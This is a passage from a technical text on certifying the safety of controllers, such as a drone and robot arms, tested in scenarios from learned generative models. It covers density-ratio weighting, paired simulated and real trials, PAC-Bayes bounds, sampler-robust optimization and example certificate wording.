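Learned generators rarely provide a density, so the engineer has to estimate the ratio. One way is to use the classifier from a two-sample test. If it gives a day a probability c of being real, the estimated ratio is c/(1 − c). The estimate is least reliable for rare conditions, where the classifier was trained on few real examples, and weighting cannot correct for scenarios the generator never produces.

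A defensive mixture addresses that problem by drawing a share α of the scenarios from a broad distribution G. The new sampler is Q′ = (1 − α)Q + αG. If no environment is more than K times as probable under P as under G, then

dP/dQ′ ≤ K/α.

For example, a written program might spread wind speeds evenly over the possible range and supply 20% of the scenarios. With K = 5, the ratio is at most 25, even where the learned generator produces nothing. Restoring the bound of 0.69% then takes about 25,000 clean scenarios. The program alone would need only 5,000, so including the learned generator makes this guarantee take five times as many scenarios. The generator may still be worth including because it finds failures in realistic conditions. K also grows quickly with the number of attributes. Five independent attributes with a factor of 5 each give K = 3,125.

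The method works best when the engineer can sample from P itself, as with a declared test distribution. If half of the scenarios come from P, the ratio never exceeds 2, whatever distribution supplies the other half, so the engineer can use that half for hazards.

### Correcting a simulator with paired real trials

Badithela and colleagues test a robot in n real environments and in simulated copies of them, then run N more simulations. Let Y be a real score and f the simulated score for the same environment. Their estimate of the average real score is

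(average of f over all n + N simulations) + (average of Y − f over the n pairs).

The second term corrects the simulator's bias. The confidence interval is valid no matter how inaccurate the simulator is, as long as all the environments are independent draws from the same distribution and the pairs are chosen at random from them.

In the paper's main experiment, a robot arm placed toy kitchen objects on a plate and received a score between 0 and 1. With 60 paired real and simulated trials and 700 more simulations, the 90% confidence interval was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 for the real trials alone. By the paper's measure, matching the narrower interval without simulation would have taken over 25% more real trials. For a second policy, whose real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.59, the corresponding figure was just over 20%. When the correlation was about −0.05, adding simulations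 gave no gain.

The interval reached its minimum width within 5,000 simulations and did not narrow further up to 50,000, because the 60 pairs were too few to estimate the bias precisely. The additional simulated objects came from a different collection than the real ones, so the assumption that both follow the same distribution held only approximately.

Pairing helps little with very rare failures. If all 60 real trials succeed, they alone give a 95% upper confidence bound of 4.9% on the failure rate. The pairs also contain no real failures, so they provide no evidence that the simulator would predict one. The method is better suited to estimating a moderate success rate than to certifying a nearly perfect controller.

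### Letting the generator propose and real data decide

Agarwal, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning*, use a generative model to train controllers and real environments to certify them. They generate 50 datasets of 50 environments each and train one controller on each dataset. The prior p₀ gives the 50 controllers equal weight. An algorithm then uses n real environments to choose new weights p, and the robot picks a controller at random according to p. With probability at least 1 − δ, its average cost in new real environments is at most

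(√(C + r) + √r)², where r = [KL(p‖p₀) + ln(2√n/δ)]/(2n)

and C is its average cost in the n real environments. This is a PAC-Bayes bound, a type of guarantee that becomes weaker as the final weights move away from the prior. A poor generator leads to worse controllers and a higher bound, but it can't make the bound false. The real environments must be independent draws from P, and the prior must not depend on them.

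In a simulated drone course that stood in for the real world, Agarwal and colleagues bounded the average fraction of 12 planned movements that the drone would fail to complete. With 980 environments, the bound was 20.9%, compared with 29.8% for an earlier method without a generator. The measured averages were 13.8% and 19.7%, respectively. With 4,480 environments, the bound fell to 16.8%. The drone could still crash in far more than 16.8% of new environments, because a crash on the last movement leaves only 1/12 of the movements incomplete. The bound therefore doesn't support the paper's interpretation that the drone would fly safely through at least 83.2% of new environments.

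In the same group's robot arm experiment, each failed grasp had a cost of 1, so the bound does limit the failure rate. Training on generated hollow cylinders and certifying on 500 digital models of mugs gave a guaranteed success rate of 94.6%, compared with 93% for an earlier method. A real arm succeeded in 29 of 30 attempts with ten mugs. This agrees with the guarantee but is weak evidence for it, since one failure in 30 independent attempts would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 15%.

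For a pass-or-fail test, a simpler calculation can give a tighter bound than PAC-Bayes. If one of the 50 controllers passes in all of 1,000 real environments, the PAC-Bayes formula bounds its failure rate at 3.0% with 99.9% confidence. Multiplying the ordinary scenario formula by the number of candidates gives a bound of 1.1% at the same confidence. PAC-Bayes is more useful when the test gives fractional scores or no controller passes everywhere.

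### Guarding against nearby samplers

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Sampler-Robust Optimization under Generative Models*, don't use real trials to correct the learned generator. They look for a decision that does well under every generator whose parameters θ are close to the learned ones, θ̂. The decision x minimises

max over ‖θ − θ̂‖ ≤ ρ of (1/N) Σ loss(x, G_θ(zᵢ)),

where the zᵢ are independent random inputs and G_θ turns each one into a scenario. Zhang and Li prove that, with high probability, the true average loss is at most this worst-case average plus an error term that shrinks roughly as 1/√N. The error term depends on how many different decisions are possible, but not on the number of parameters in the generator.

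The theorem's coverage condition requires some generator within distance ρ to reproduce the true distribution exactly. If no nearby generator produces downdraughts at the right rate, the guarantee does not apply. Real data can make the condition more or less plausible, but the same limit as before applies to rare events. The loss must also change gradually with the scenario, which rules out a pass-or-fail result. An engineer could instead use a loss that rises gradually to 1 as the drone approaches an obstacle, which would be stricter than counting crashes.

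Zhang and Li tested the method on share portfolios. In a controlled experiment, one generator represented the real market and a second was trained on its output. An ordinary portfolio had an average utility of 0.0103 under the learned generator but a true utility of 0.0045. The robust portfolio had the same true utility, and its worst-case estimate was below that, at 0.0028. The robust method therefore removed the overestimate but did not improve the true utility.

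With real share prices, the robust portfolios had a daily volatility of 1.34% instead of 1.86%, and their largest loss from a peak averaged 10.2% instead of 14.8%. These results exclude one of 20 runs, in which the generator failed a check for mode collapse and similar faults. Zhang and Li chose ρ = 0.3 because it worked well on validation data, but that doesn't show that the coverage condition holds.

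### Two certificates for the same controller

After 1,000 clean scenarios from a learned weather generator, the drone's engineer could write:

> The frozen controller met the safety specification in all 1,000 independent scenarios drawn from weather generator version 3, whose weights and settings were fixed. With 99.9% confidence over the draw of these scenarios, it would violate the specification in at most 0.69% of further scenarios from this generator.

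This certificate needs no real data. It should identify the generator precisely, including any filter or prompt.

A certificate about the valley has to include the mismatch. Let m be the probability of real days of a kind that the generator doesn't produce. Suppose that, on all other days, real failures are at most M times as common as failures in the generator's output. Then

P(B) ≤ m + M · Q(B).

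Suppose also that the engineer has 3,000 independent real days that played no part in training, and none belongs to a missing kind on a list fixed beforehand. This limits m to 0.1% at 95% confidence. With M = 2, the certificate could read:

> With at least 94.9% confidence, the frozen controller breaks the safety specification on at most 1.5% of days in this valley. This allows 0.1% for kinds of day the generator does not produce, based on 3,000 real days, and twice the generator's limit of 0.69% for all other days. The factor of two is an assumption.

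The confidence is 94.9% because the two limits can be wrong with probabilities of 5% and 0.1%. A comparison with weather records might contradict the factor of two, and paired flights could provide some evidence for it, but generated scenarios cannot support it. If nobody has evidence for any such factor, the bound becomes 0.69% plus the unknown total variation distance between the generator and the valley.

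If there were no failures in 100,000 generated scenarios, the second part of the bound would fall to 0.014% and the total to 0.11%, almost all of it from the limit on missing kinds of day. The 3,000 days must also represent the conditions in which the drone will fly. If the drone moves to another valley, the first certificate still holds for the generator, but the second no longer applies.
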